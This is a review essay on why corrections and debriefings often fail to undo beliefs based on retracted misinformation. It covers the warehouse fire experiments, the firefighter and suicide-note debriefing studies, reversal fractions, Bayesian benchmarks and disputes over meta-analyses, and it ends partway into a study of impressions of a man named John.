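# Continued Influence of Retracted Misinformation: Why Corrections Often Fail to Undo a Belief

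## What it means to undo a belief

People who learn that information was false often keep using it in their reasoning. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s, under two names. In *belief perseverance*, a belief survives after the evidence that produced it is discredited. In the *continued-influence effect*, people rely on false information in later inferences after it has been corrected, often even though they remember and accept the correction. The two literatures developed around different experiments but overlap a good deal. Both matter to anyone who relies on corrections, including newspapers, health agencies, courts, and engineers who argue that a false statement does no harm because someone can correct it later.

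The review *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard example, a fictitious news story about a warehouse fire. Readers get the story in short messages. In one, the police pass on reports that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had stood in a closet where the wiring may have short-circuited. Several messages later, a police investigator writes that the closet had been empty. When the readers then answer questions about the smoke and the explosions, many still mention the paint and the gas.

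The message about the paint is *misinformation*, which is false or unsupported information first presented as true, whatever the sender's intent. The police in the story may have been mistaken. In *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "disinformation" for falsehoods spread to harm or deceive. The message about the empty closet is a *retraction*, a statement that earlier information was false or groundless, with nothing offered in its place. A *correction* is any message meant to undo misinformation, from a bare retraction to a detailed rebuttal with the true account. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) added the discovery of gasoline-soaked rags to the retraction in one version of the fire story, which gave readers another cause to replace the paint.

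*Debriefing* means telling participants after an experiment that they were deceived, and how. Researchers who show people falsehoods have an ethical duty to correct them, and saying only that some of the material was untrue is usually too vague to do so. Yet *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) cites a count in which fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported debriefing participants about the specific falsehoods.

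### What there is to restore

Whether a correction worked can be judged by a person's stated belief, the inferences they draw, their attitude toward the people involved, or what they have already done. A correction can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

Stated belief is the easiest to measure. A researcher asks whether the closet held paint, or how likely it is on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure inferences, the researcher asks an *inference question*, which does not mention the misinformation but whose answer shows whether the person is using it, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" When Johnson and Seifert asked outright what was responsible for the fire, 13.1 percent of readers named the paint and gas, yet 64.5 percent referred to those materials at some point as though they had been there. Those percentages pool corrected and uncorrected readers, so they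 show only how much the results of the two kinds of question can differ. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* gives a cleaner count. Among people who read the fire story with a plain correction, 65 percent acknowledged the correction and still referred to the misinformation at least once. With a story about a van crash, the figure was 22 percent. People can therefore accept a correction and still use the misinformation, but how often they do so depends heavily on the story.

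Misinformation can also keep affecting people's attitudes after they stop believing it. In three experiments, Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed Americans mock social media posts about invented candidates. Participants gave lower ratings to candidates who had been accused of misconduct, even after a factual refutation, than to candidates who had never been accused. The gap shrank by about half within 20 to 30 minutes but remained two days later.

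The evidence on attitudes is inconsistent, though. Three experiments on impressions of a man called John, reported in *Did he or didn't he?*, produced mixed results. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) tested real misinformation and fact-checks during the 2020 US election in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*. Neither moved feelings toward politicians and political groups by as much as a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, so there was hardly any attitude change to undo. The results probably differ from those for invented politicians because voters already had settled feelings about the real ones, whereas participants knew only a short biography and two posts about the invented ones.

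Decisions differ from the rest because they are made at a particular time, and a correction that arrives earlier can still change a plan. Greene and Murphy found that fabricated COVID-19 stories slightly changed people's health intentions (one story cut willingness to download a contact-tracing app by about 5 percent), and that the effects were gone a week after a detailed debriefing. A correction that arrives after the decision can at best change the next one. Many parents declined to vaccinate their children because of the unsupported claim that a vaccine causes autism. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that this led to a marked rise in preventable disease, along with hospital stays and deaths. Fully correcting a parent's belief about the vaccine later does not undo a case of measles the child has already had.

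### Restored to what?

Many studies compare people who saw misinformation and a correction with people who saw only the misinformation. This comparison can show that a correction helps, but as Siebert and Siebert (2024) point out in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, it cannot show how fully the correction undoes the misinformation's effect, because it includes no baseline for what people would have believed without the misinformation. Researchers use three baselines: the person's own earlier belief, the beliefs of people who never saw the misinformation, and the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes.

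Siebert and Siebert used each person's own earlier belief as the baseline. They asked 876 young adults in Britain whether remote work makes companies more productive, showed them a fabricated article in favor of remote work, retracted it, and then gave most of them a further treatment meant to remove any remaining effect. They measured opinion at the start and again after each step. This design let them identify the 364 participants who showed belief perseverance, whom an average over the whole sample would have obscured. People who answer the same question four times may try to stay consistent, so the researchers drew different statements from a larger pool each time. An earlier belief is not much use as a baseline for something like the warehouse fire, because nobody has an opinion about a fictitious fire before reading about it.

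The *never-exposed baseline* is the beliefs of comparable people who never encountered the misinformation. Experimenters measure it by randomly assigning some readers to a version of the story without the false claim. The baseline is rarely zero. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, ran the fire experiment in French and had readers divide 60 points among possible answers to six inference questions. Readers who had never heard of paint in the closet still gave an average of 15.8 points to the answers that fit it. Readers who had heard the claim and its retraction gave 21.7. The *residual influence* is the difference that remains between exposed people and the never-exposed baseline after correction, here 5.9 points.

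Readers who see only a correction may not count as never exposed to the misinformation, because the correction can itself mention it. Laurent and colleagues discuss an earlier replication in which control readers saw only the correction, which mentioned the paint and gas. Those readers brought up the materials as often as readers who had seen the original claim. The correction may have worked completely, or it may have planted the idea by itself, and the comparison cannot show which.

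Bayes' rule provides a different kind of standard. It can be used to calculate what someone ought to believe given everything they have heard, including the claim, the retraction and the sources of both. That belief can serve as the standard even if no group of people holds it.

Whether a correction counts as successful can depend on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Two groups of residents rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that a local bakery caused a food poisoning outbreak, and both start at 40. Both then read a laboratory finding that points to a different business. The first group reads nothing else and drops to 10. The second group also reads a false report that inspectors had closed the bakery the year before, and it rises to 60. A retraction of that report brings the second group back to 40. This is a full recovery compared with the group's own earlier belief, but it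 is 30 points too high compared with the first group, because the laboratory finding should have lowered the second group's rating too and the false report has cancelled its effect. Which comparison Bayes' rule supports depends on how much reason the residents have to trust the retraction.

### The reversal fraction

Raw points are hard to compare across studies, since one falsehood may move people by 5 points and another by 50. The *reversal fraction* is the share of the shift caused by misinformation that a correction removes:

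reversal fraction = (belief after misinformation − belief after correction) / (belief after misinformation − never-exposed baseline)

Suppose people rate a claim on a 100-point scale. Those who never saw the misinformation rate it 30, those who saw only the misinformation rate it 70, and those who also saw the correction rate it 40. The misinformation shifted ratings by 70 − 30 = 40 points. The correction removed 70 − 40 = 30 of them, leaving a residual influence of 10 points. The reversal fraction is therefore 30/40 = 0.75, where 1 means full reversal and 0 means none. In the bakery example, the fraction is (60 − 40)/(60 − 10) = 0.4, even though the residents ended where they began.

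Computing the reversal fraction requires three groups: one without the false claim, one with it, and one with the claim and its correction. *Did he or didn't he?* used this design. Some participants read that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, some read that statement and later its retraction, and some read a neutral statement instead. The French fire experiment had no group with an uncorrected claim, so it can be used to calculate residual influence but not the reversal fraction.

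The reversal fraction can also exceed 1. In the election experiments of Coppock and colleagues, misinformation raised belief in false claims by 4.3 points on average and fact-checks then lowered it by 10.5, for a reversal fraction of about 2.4. This looks like overcorrection, with people doubting the claims more than if they had never seen them, but some people in the control group had probably seen the claims already, because they had been circulating online for thirteen days on average before the researchers tested them. If so, the control group believed the claims more than people who had never seen them would, and the fact-checks were partly undoing exposure from before the experiment. The fraction is also less reliable when misinformation has barely changed belief, because a modest error in a denominator as small as 4.3 changes the result a lot. In such cases, it is safer to rely on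 the changes in points.

The reversal fraction is calculated separately for each thing a correction might restore. The same correction can score near 1 on stated belief and much lower on inference questions, so a reversal fraction means little unless the reader knows which question produced it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the degree of belief that a body of evidence warrants. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4. The rule is then one multiplication:

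posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a reader thinks it 20 percent likely that the closet held paint and expects the police to be right about such things 80 percent of the time. That 80 percent is the *source reliability*, the probability the receiver assigns to a source reporting what is true. Assume for simplicity that the police must report either paint or no paint. The chance that they report paint is 0.8 if there was paint and 0.2 if there was none. When they report paint, the likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4, the odds rise from 1/4 to 1, and the reader should now think paint 50 percent likely. If a separate source that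 the reader expects to be right only 60 percent of the time then denies the report, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.6. The reader ends at 40 percent, well above the original 20, without having made any error of reasoning.

Evidence that is equally probable whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave belief unchanged, but people do not always treat it that way. In the experiments of *Fooling Yourself* (2026), uninformative signals led participants to report a belief of 0.5, as if they had discarded what they had learned earlier. The researchers then calculated what Bayes' rule prescribed after the next informative signal in two ways, once starting from 0.5 and once from the belief each participant had reported before the reset. Participants' later reports deviated from the prediction based on the pre-reset belief, toward the one based on 0.5. The experiments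 were not about retractions, but research on retractions faces the same difficulty. Bayes' rule prescribes a belief only relative to a prior and a set of likelihoods, so researchers who use it as a benchmark have to say where those came from.

A *guarantee* about an AI system is a claim, proved or backed by a stated bound, that the system's behavior will satisfy a written specification under listed assumptions. If the specification treats a misleading statement as harmless when a correction follows, the guarantee protects people only as far as the correction reverses the statement's effects on their beliefs, inferences, attitudes and decisions.

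## Beliefs that survive debriefing

Beliefs often survive debriefing, even though it should be an easy case for a correction. The experimenters made up the falsehood themselves, so they know exactly what was false, and they usually explain it within minutes.

### False scores on a suicide-note test

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates in total, all female. Participants tried to tell authentic suicide notes from inauthentic ones, a task that supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy. They then received a randomly assigned score. The website Changing Minds, in *Belief Perseverance*, gives the three possible scores as 10, 17 and 24 correct out of 25.

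In the debriefing, the researchers explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random. Participants then rated their own ability and predicted how well they would do at the task in future. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), a later paper co-written by two of the three researchers, reports that participants understood and accepted the debriefing, but the discredited scores still heavily influenced their ratings and predictions. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally good at the task, so the false scores are the only plausible source of the difference in their answers.

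The second experiment added observers, who watched a participant receive her score and then overheard her debriefing. The observers also kept their first impression of her ability. This makes it hard to attribute the effect to pride or embarrassment, because an observer has little stake in someone else's score.

Some participants received a longer *process debriefing*, in which the researchers also explained belief perseverance, the tendency of a first impression to outlast the evidence for it. Ross and colleagues found that this generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of their own ability. The reason is less clear. Participants may have reconsidered what they thought of themselves, or they may have worked out which answer the researchers now regarded as unbiased and given it. Self-ratings collected right after the explanation cannot separate these possibilities.

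### Firefighters and risk

People might cling to a test score because it is personal, so Anderson and colleagues chose a question that few students care about, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. They gave Stanford undergraduates two invented case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of a failure, along with each man's answers to five choices between a risky and a cautious option. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred the risky options, and the other half read that he preferred the cautious ones.

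In the first experiment, with 70 students, everyone who read the cases also wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two thirds of them then learned in writing that the researchers had invented information to fit the relationship each student was assigned and did not know the true one. The researchers asked these students to answer the remaining questions from their personal beliefs. A control group of ten never learned which firefighter had succeeded.

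The second experiment, with 60 students, varied whether students wrote an explanation before the debriefing. The researchers also made the debriefing more complete by retracting the information about both the firefighters' success and their answers to the dilemmas. In the first experiment, they had retracted only one of the two.

In one of the final measures, students read five new dilemmas and estimated what percentage of superior firefighters, and what percentage of unsuccessful ones, would choose the risky option. The table gives the first percentage minus the second, so a positive number means the students expected better firefighters to take more risks.

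| Group | Cases favored risk | Cases favored caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explanation, no debriefing | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| Experiment 1: explanation, debriefing | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, no debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Experiment 2: explanation, debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, debriefing | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

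The control group in the first experiment averaged 19.4, so students tended to favor risk-takers even without the cases. Fully effective debriefing would have closed the gap between the two kinds of case, but in the first experiment the gap shrank by 29 percent. In the second, it shrank by 55 percent among students who had not written an explanation. Among those who had, it was only 16 percent smaller than in the undebriefed group.

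Anderson and colleagues concluded from the first experiment that the students' theories "survived virtually intact," since the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant. That overstates the result, because a drop of 29 percent can easily go undetected with ten or twenty students in each group, and the larger drop in the second experiment was significant. When students predicted whether four new trainees would succeed, the difference left after debriefing was too small to be significant among those who had not written an explanation. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that people keep a good part of a belief based on two invented cases, and keep more of it if they have explained it to themselves.

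The second experiment also had no group of students who wrote an explanation but were not debriefed. Writing an explanation might have strengthened the belief before the debriefing, in which case the debriefing removed more than 16 percent. The first experiment did include such a group, and its gap was 52.7 points, smaller than the 80.6 points among students in the second experiment who wrote nothing and were not debriefed. This comparison is weak evidence because it crosses two small experiments, but it does not suggest that explaining strengthened the initial belief.

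The students seem to have believed the debriefing. In interviews afterward, all of them could describe what the researchers had retracted, and none suspected that the debriefing was itself a trick. They thought the cases were irrelevant because the relationship was obviously real. One student who had read the cases favoring risk warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite, although students in the other group were defending that view.

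### Why an explanation can outlast its evidence

Anderson and colleagues proposed that people who learn of a surprising relationship look for a cause. A student who reads about a successful risk-taking firefighter pictures someone running into a fire to save a family while a timid colleague stands by. A student who reads about a successful cautious firefighter pictures someone who weighs the dangers first, while a reckless colleague rushes in and endangers everybody. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on the case that prompted it, so the student still has a reason to expect the relationship after the researchers withdraw the case. Likewise, a scientist who has worked out why early humans would have settled in a region may go on thinking they lived there after the fossils turn out to be worthless.

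Memory can help a false belief survive debriefing. Someone who is told she scored well on the suicide-note task may recall times when she guessed a friend's mood correctly, while someone told she scored badly may recall misjudging one. These memories can be accurate, but the false score affects which ones come to mind, and they remain as evidence after debriefing.

The first firefighter experiment partly tests this account. Some students gave a general reason why risk-taking or caution would help a firefighter, while others only restated how the two cases differed. Only a general reason should still support the belief once the cases are discredited, and the students who gave one did hold on to their belief more strongly. In the second experiment, the correlation was in the same direction but was not significant. Students chose what to write, and those who found the relationship more convincing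 to begin with may also have been readier to generalize, so the randomly assigned writing task is better evidence.

The same account makes some perseverance look reasonable. If a false report leads someone to think of a real mechanism or remember a real observation, that person has learned something that the retraction does not refute. Anderson and colleagues accept this for individual cases. But they point out that their two groups moved in opposite directions from where they would have started, and that the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students had assumed. At least one group must therefore have ended further from the truth.

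Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985), in *The Transparency of Denial*, doubted that explanation fully accounts for perseverance. They told some participants before giving them feedback that it would be false. These participants had no reason to explain a score they already knew was meaningless, so if perseverance depended on explanations formed while people still believed the evidence, the warning should have prevented it. Their later judgments still leaned toward the feedback. A defender of the explanation account could reply that people sometimes explain things they do not believe, and that merely imagining being good at a task may bring supporting memories to mind. But then explanations would not require belief, and a warning in advance would protect people less than it appears to.

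A second process may also be involved in the firefighter results, because students who had not written anything still kept some of their belief. They may have explained the cases silently, or hearing a claim may be enough to create some belief that a denial does not fully remove. Explanation probably strengthens perseverance without being its only cause.

### Why research ethics relies on debriefing

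All of these experiments depended on deceiving participants, who therefore could not give fully informed consent. The American Psychological Association's 2002 guidelines allow such deception only when a study's expected value justifies it, and they require researchers to explain the deception as soon as possible and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions (cited in Greenspan and Loftus, 2021, *What happens after debriefing?*). Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) note in *Unringing the bell* that most psychological associations, including the British and Irish ones, also mandate debriefing after deceptive research.

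In the United States, review boards that approve research on people require debriefing statements. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, connect this requirement to the Belmont Report, the 1979 government document whose principle of beneficence calls on researchers to protect participants from harm. A debriefing that leaves a false belief in place does not satisfy that principle, even if a board approved its wording, because participants leave with a harm they did not agree to.

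Participants may also suspect that the debriefing is part of the deception, because they have just learned that the experimenter lied to them. The term "process debriefing" has also acquired a looser meaning. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* uses it for a conversation in which the researcher gently probes for suspicion, gradually explains the deception and then gives the study's true purpose. Its stated goals do not include Ross and colleagues' addition, a warning to participants that the false belief may persist.

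### Which debriefings worked

Greenspan and Loftus tested how different debriefings affected memories of a filmed theft. In their second study, 439 undergraduates watched a video of the theft and answered questions about it. For about half of them, the questions included two false details: that a woman's gray jacket was red, and that the thief had stolen a camera rather than a wallet. The students then received no debriefing, a typical one that told them the study involved misinformation, or an enhanced one that also explained how memory errors arise. The enhanced debriefing identified the false detail about the stolen item but not the one about the jacket.

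About eight days later, the researchers asked again. Among students who had initially accepted the false stolen item, 76 percent still chose it after no debriefing, 65 percent after the typical one, and 18 percent after the enhanced one. For the jacket, the figures were 77, 78 and 74 percent. The lesson about memory errors had almost no effect on students' answers about the jacket, which nobody had named. Apparently, they could not tell from a general warning which of their memories to distrust.

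Greene and Murphy also named each falsehood in their study of fabricated COVID-19 stories. They showed participants each false story again, said they had made it up, and added true information about the topic. A week later, the 1,547 remaining participants rated the false stories they had seen before at 18.9 out of 100 for truthfulness, compared with 22.1 for false stories that were new to them. The study had no group without debriefing, because Greene and Murphy were unwilling to leave health misinformation uncorrected during a pandemic, but there was no sign of leftover belief on average in the comparison with new stories.

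The average obscures how many participants still believed one of the stories after debriefing. That story linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy at the center of a data privacy scandal. Roughly 28 percent of those who saw it in the first session rated it more likely true than false. At the end of the follow-up, after a debriefing that again called the story fabricated, about 22 percent of participants still said they believed it. The two questions were worded differently, so the difference between these figures does not measure the debriefing's effect. Fewer than 10 percent had initially believed each of the other three stories, so there was much less belief for a debriefing to correct.

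Standard debriefings did worse in experiments by Clayton and colleagues. COVID-19 misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with a group that saw unrelated content. Among people debriefed before their hesitancy was measured, the increase was still 8.4 points, a reversal fraction of 0.41. The true fraction could be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.9, but the remaining 8.4-point increase is clearly distinguishable from zero. Debriefing worked more consistently when the same researchers tested harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

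Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Participants read a detailed fact-check immediately after answering the questions for which the study had misled them, and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information. In two studies with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The button makes the result harder to interpret, because people who had to affirm, for instance, that there is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab may have answered the next question to match without changing their minds. The researchers call for longer studies to find out whether the changes are sincere and lasting. They also tested the fact-check and the affirmation only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

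### Belief without memory, and memory without belief

Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) found in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* that most false childhood memories can be undone, even though they might seem harder to correct than a news story because people come to experience them as their own past. Participants' parents supplied plausible events that never happened, such as getting lost, and interviewers asked participants about them over three sessions. When the interviewers pressed participants to remember, 56 percent reported a false memory by the end of the third session. The interviewers then explained that memories sometimes come from photographs or family stories and that people can remember things that never occurred. The rate fell to about 25 percent, and to 5 percent a year later, after a full debriefing.

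Belief fell more slowly. According to Greene and colleagues' account of the study, around 60 percent of participants who had faced the strongest pressure still accepted that the event had happened right after they heard the explanation about memory. They had not yet learned that the event was invented, and they had some reason to trust what their parents had supposedly said. About a quarter still accepted or remembered it after a year. In their own study, Greene and colleagues used a direct debriefing with 123 adults after two interviews had suggested that each got lost in a shopping center at age five. They explained over a video call that the event was false and where it had come from, and they describe the debriefing as successful.

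Conversely, debriefing often undermines a belief but leaves something like a memory behind, which psychologists call a *nonbelieved memory*. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) found this in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, after using doctored videos to convince participants that they had performed actions they had not. Greenspan and Loftus recount another experiment in which a participant accepted that a childhood balloon ride had never taken place but added, "I really still have images of the balloon." A study that counts such images as failures of debriefing will find many more failures than one that counts only lasting beliefs.

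### What separates the successes from the failures

Naming the specific falsehood clearly helps, as the results for the jacket and the stolen item show, since nearly everything else was held constant. But it isn't enough, because beliefs persisted even when Ross and colleagues told participants exactly which score was false, and when the researchers in the second firefighter experiment retracted both cases in full.

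The more important difference may be between the falsehood and what people conclude from it. Greenspan and Loftus named the stolen item and then asked about that same item. In the firefighter experiments, the researchers withdrew two case histories and then asked about firefighters in general. They also said that they did not know the true relationship, so students had no correct answer to replace their theory. Vaccine hesitancy is also a conclusion that people draw partly from claims they have read, and it outlasted a standard debriefing. This could explain why process debriefing succeeded, since the researchers addressed participants' conclusions about themselves as well as the score. No experiment has varied all of these features together, so this explanation is an inference from studies with different materials and participants.

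Anderson and colleagues suggested, but did not test, having people explain after the debriefing why the opposite relationship might hold. A student who had pictured only a brave firefighter succeeding would then also have to picture a reckless one failing.

People can still feel rejected after learning that the rejection was staged, so feelings may need a different remedy from beliefs. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, gave participants false negative feedback and found that lower well-being persisted for a day or longer despite debriefing. In related experiments, supposed fellow players excluded participants from a virtual ball-tossing game. The type of debriefing reputed to be most effective did not significantly improve their mood, and some aftereffects lasted for hours.

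## The continued-influence effect and its size

In studies of the continued-influence effect, participants read about an invented event much as they would follow breaking news. They have no stake in what caused it. A character in the story, such as a police investigator, makes the correction, so participants do not have to trust an experimenter who has just admitted lying to them.

### The warehouse fire, message by message

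Most of these experiments derive from a 1988 experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, which used the story of the warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave an adapted version to 64 students at the University of Michigan. Each student read a booklet of 13 short messages, one per page, without turning back. The fifth message placed the paint and gas cylinders in the closet. Some students read in the next message that the closet had been empty, while others didn't read this until the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty, with no mention of paint or gas.

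The students wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten inference questions, such as why the fire was so intense or why an insurer might refuse a claim. Only the last two questions asked whether the students had noticed a correction or contradiction, because asking earlier would have reminded them of the retraction just before the inference questions. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers consistent with paint and gas having been stored carelessly.

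The 1992 groups are enough to show residual influence, but measuring how much a retraction reduces a false claim's influence also requires a group that reads the claim without a retraction. Johnson and Seifert included such a group in both of their 1993 experiments. The table gives the average counts per student.

| Experiment and group | Inferences that fit paint and gas | Direct references to paint and gas |
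|---|---|---|
| 1992: never exposed | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1992: retracted in the next message | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1992: retracted near the end | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 1993, 61 students: paint and gas in a shop across the street | 1.13 | – |
| 1993, 61 students: unretracted | 3.88 | – |
| 1993, 61 students: retracted | 3.40 | – |
| 1993, 81 students: never exposed, evidence of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |
| 1993, 81 students: unretracted | 4.32 | 3.47 |
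| 1993, 81 students: retracted | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| 1993, 81 students: retracted, evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |

In 1992, students who read the retraction made roughly three times as many inferences involving paint and gas as students who were never told about them. Whether the retraction came immediately or near the end made no significant difference.

In the 1993 experiments, a bare retraction had very little measured effect. The counts give reversal fractions of about 0.17 in the experiment with 61 students and 0.08 in the one with 81. Both figures are rough because each group had only about twenty students, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The baselines are also imperfect, since one baseline group had read about paint and gas in a nearby shop and the other had evidence of arson to explain the fire.

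Retractions did more in later experiments with the same story. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran it online with 78 Americans, and a plain retraction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas. In a larger online experiment with 365 people, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, found that readers who saw no retraction referred to the misinformation about 2.9 times as often as readers who saw a plain one, so the retraction removed about two thirds of the references. The experiment had no group that never saw the misinformation, but the reversal fraction would be at least that high, because any references people make without exposure reduce the effect that a retraction has to undo.

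### Remembering the retraction and using the claim anyway

Forgetting the retraction does not seem to explain these results. In 1992, everyone who read the retraction near the end of the story recalled it, as did 90.9 percent of those who read it immediately. Johnson and Seifert found the same pattern when they analyzed only the students who recalled it. The groups also remembered the rest of the story about equally well, so the exposed students were not just worse readers.

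People can remember a retraction and still rely on the retracted information because recalling the correction and explaining the event are different tasks. A student asked "What was the point of the investigator's second message?" only has to report that the closet was empty. Answering "What could have caused the explosions?" requires a cause, which the empty closet doesn't provide. Paint and gas cylinders would explain the explosions, and a student can give that answer without thinking about the retraction.

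This rules out the possibility that students lost the retraction from memory, but it may still fail to come to mind when they need it. Researchers counted a student as remembering the retraction if it appeared in the free recall or in answers to later questions, including some that asked directly about corrections. Students who remembered it by this measure may not have been thinking of it when they explained the explosions. Psychologists disagree about whether this retrieval failure or the missing cause matters more.

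### What the meta-analyses measured

Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, averaged the results of 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation. The average remaining effect was a correlation of r = −.05, which is very small on a scale from −1 to 1 and only just statistically significant (p = .045). More influence remained when a credible source had made the false claim, when people had encountered it repeatedly, and when time passed before the correction. The finding about delay doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1992 experiment, where the longer delay was only a few pages of reading.

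Other meta-analyses produced much larger numbers because they measured how much a correction helps compared with leaving the misinformation uncorrected. They often report d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) reports that a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found a benefit of d = 1.14 to 1.33, which is very large. A 2018 analysis by Walter and Murphy found r = .35, equivalent to a d of about 0.75.

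Misinformation about science seemed to be an exception. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, analyzed 205 effects from 74 reports with 60,861 participants and found an average of d = 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. After they fixed some coding errors, the average was 0.11, based on 245 effects. They concluded that attempts to debunk this kind of misinformation failed on average. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and reproduced its main results. Researchers have instead disputed how to interpret the average.

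Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the average pooled improvement after a correction, counted as positive, with the influence that remained afterward, counted as negative. Suppose misinformation raises belief from 30 to 70 and a correction lowers it to 50. The correction has removed 20 points and left 20, so adding +20 and −20 gives zero, even though the correction worked. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two kinds of effect in the updated data and found an average improvement of d = 0.48 and an average remaining influence of d = 0.39.

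Chan and Albarracín replied that they had never claimed corrections had no effect, and they put the improvement at d = 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They defended pooling partly because only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects. They also suspected that publication bias distorted the two sets of results in opposite ways. Researchers who study corrections may not publish corrections that failed, while those who study persistence may not publish cases where little belief persisted. If so, published averages exaggerate both how much corrections achieve and how much influence remains.

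By their own definition, a pooled effect of zero means that corrections remove about half of the misinformation's effect (a reversal fraction of about 0.5), which hardly justifies calling the attempts unsuccessful. Simmons's separate averages give a similar figure, 0.48/(0.48 + 0.39) ≈ 0.55. This figure is approximate because the two averages come largely from different experiments, and Simmons advises against citing any of the averages because the studies differ so much.

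### Why "half" and "−.05" can both be right

Psychologists often say that a retraction at most halves the number of references to misinformation. This is compatible with a residual effect of r = −.05 because the two figures use different baselines. The first compares people who saw a retraction with people who saw only the misinformation, while the second compares people who saw a retraction with people who never saw the misinformation.

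The outcomes also differ, and corrections that remove the same fraction of the misinformation's effect can leave very different correlations. Suppose a survey asks people to rate a claim from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. People average 50 if they never saw the misinformation, 54 if they saw it uncorrected, and 52 if they saw it corrected. The correction has removed half the effect, and the remaining 2 points are a tenth of a standard deviation, or a correlation of about .05. Now suppose that readers of a fire story average no references to paint if they never heard of it, four if they read the claim, and two if they also read the retraction, with a standard deviation of two. The retraction has again removed half the effect, but the remainder is a full standard deviation, or a correlation of about .45. The correlations differ only because the misinformation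 moved the story's readers much further relative to the standard deviation.

The warehouse fire is closer to the second case. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek cite a residual of d = 1.52 for one of Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments. In their French replication, they found 0.69, equivalent to a correlation of about .33. The replication had only 44 participants, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. An average of .05 across the literature is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular claim will linger. Residuals in opposite directions can also cancel out in that average.

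In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, an experiment with articles about a hospital, the misinformation had no significant remaining effect on average among 205 people who saw a correction. That average seems to combine two opposite effects. People who had read a false unfavorable article still thought worse of the hospital, while those who had read a false favorable one moved slightly against its claim. Both groups ended up with a less favorable view of the hospital, and the effects cancelled out only because the study measured each in the direction of the article.

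### Where retractions work fully

Impressions of people are the best-studied case in which the effect often fails to appear. In the three experiments in *Did he or didn’t he?* (Mickelberg and colleagues, 2025), participants read 27 statements about the behavior of a man named John, most of them bland, such as that he liked to sing in the car. The thirteenth statement accused him of something damning, which in one experiment was an affair. Two statements later, participants learned that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist, a detail meant to tie the accusation into a coherent story. In the retraction group, the nineteenth statement withdrew the accusation. Participants then rated how likable John was and answered inference questions about him.

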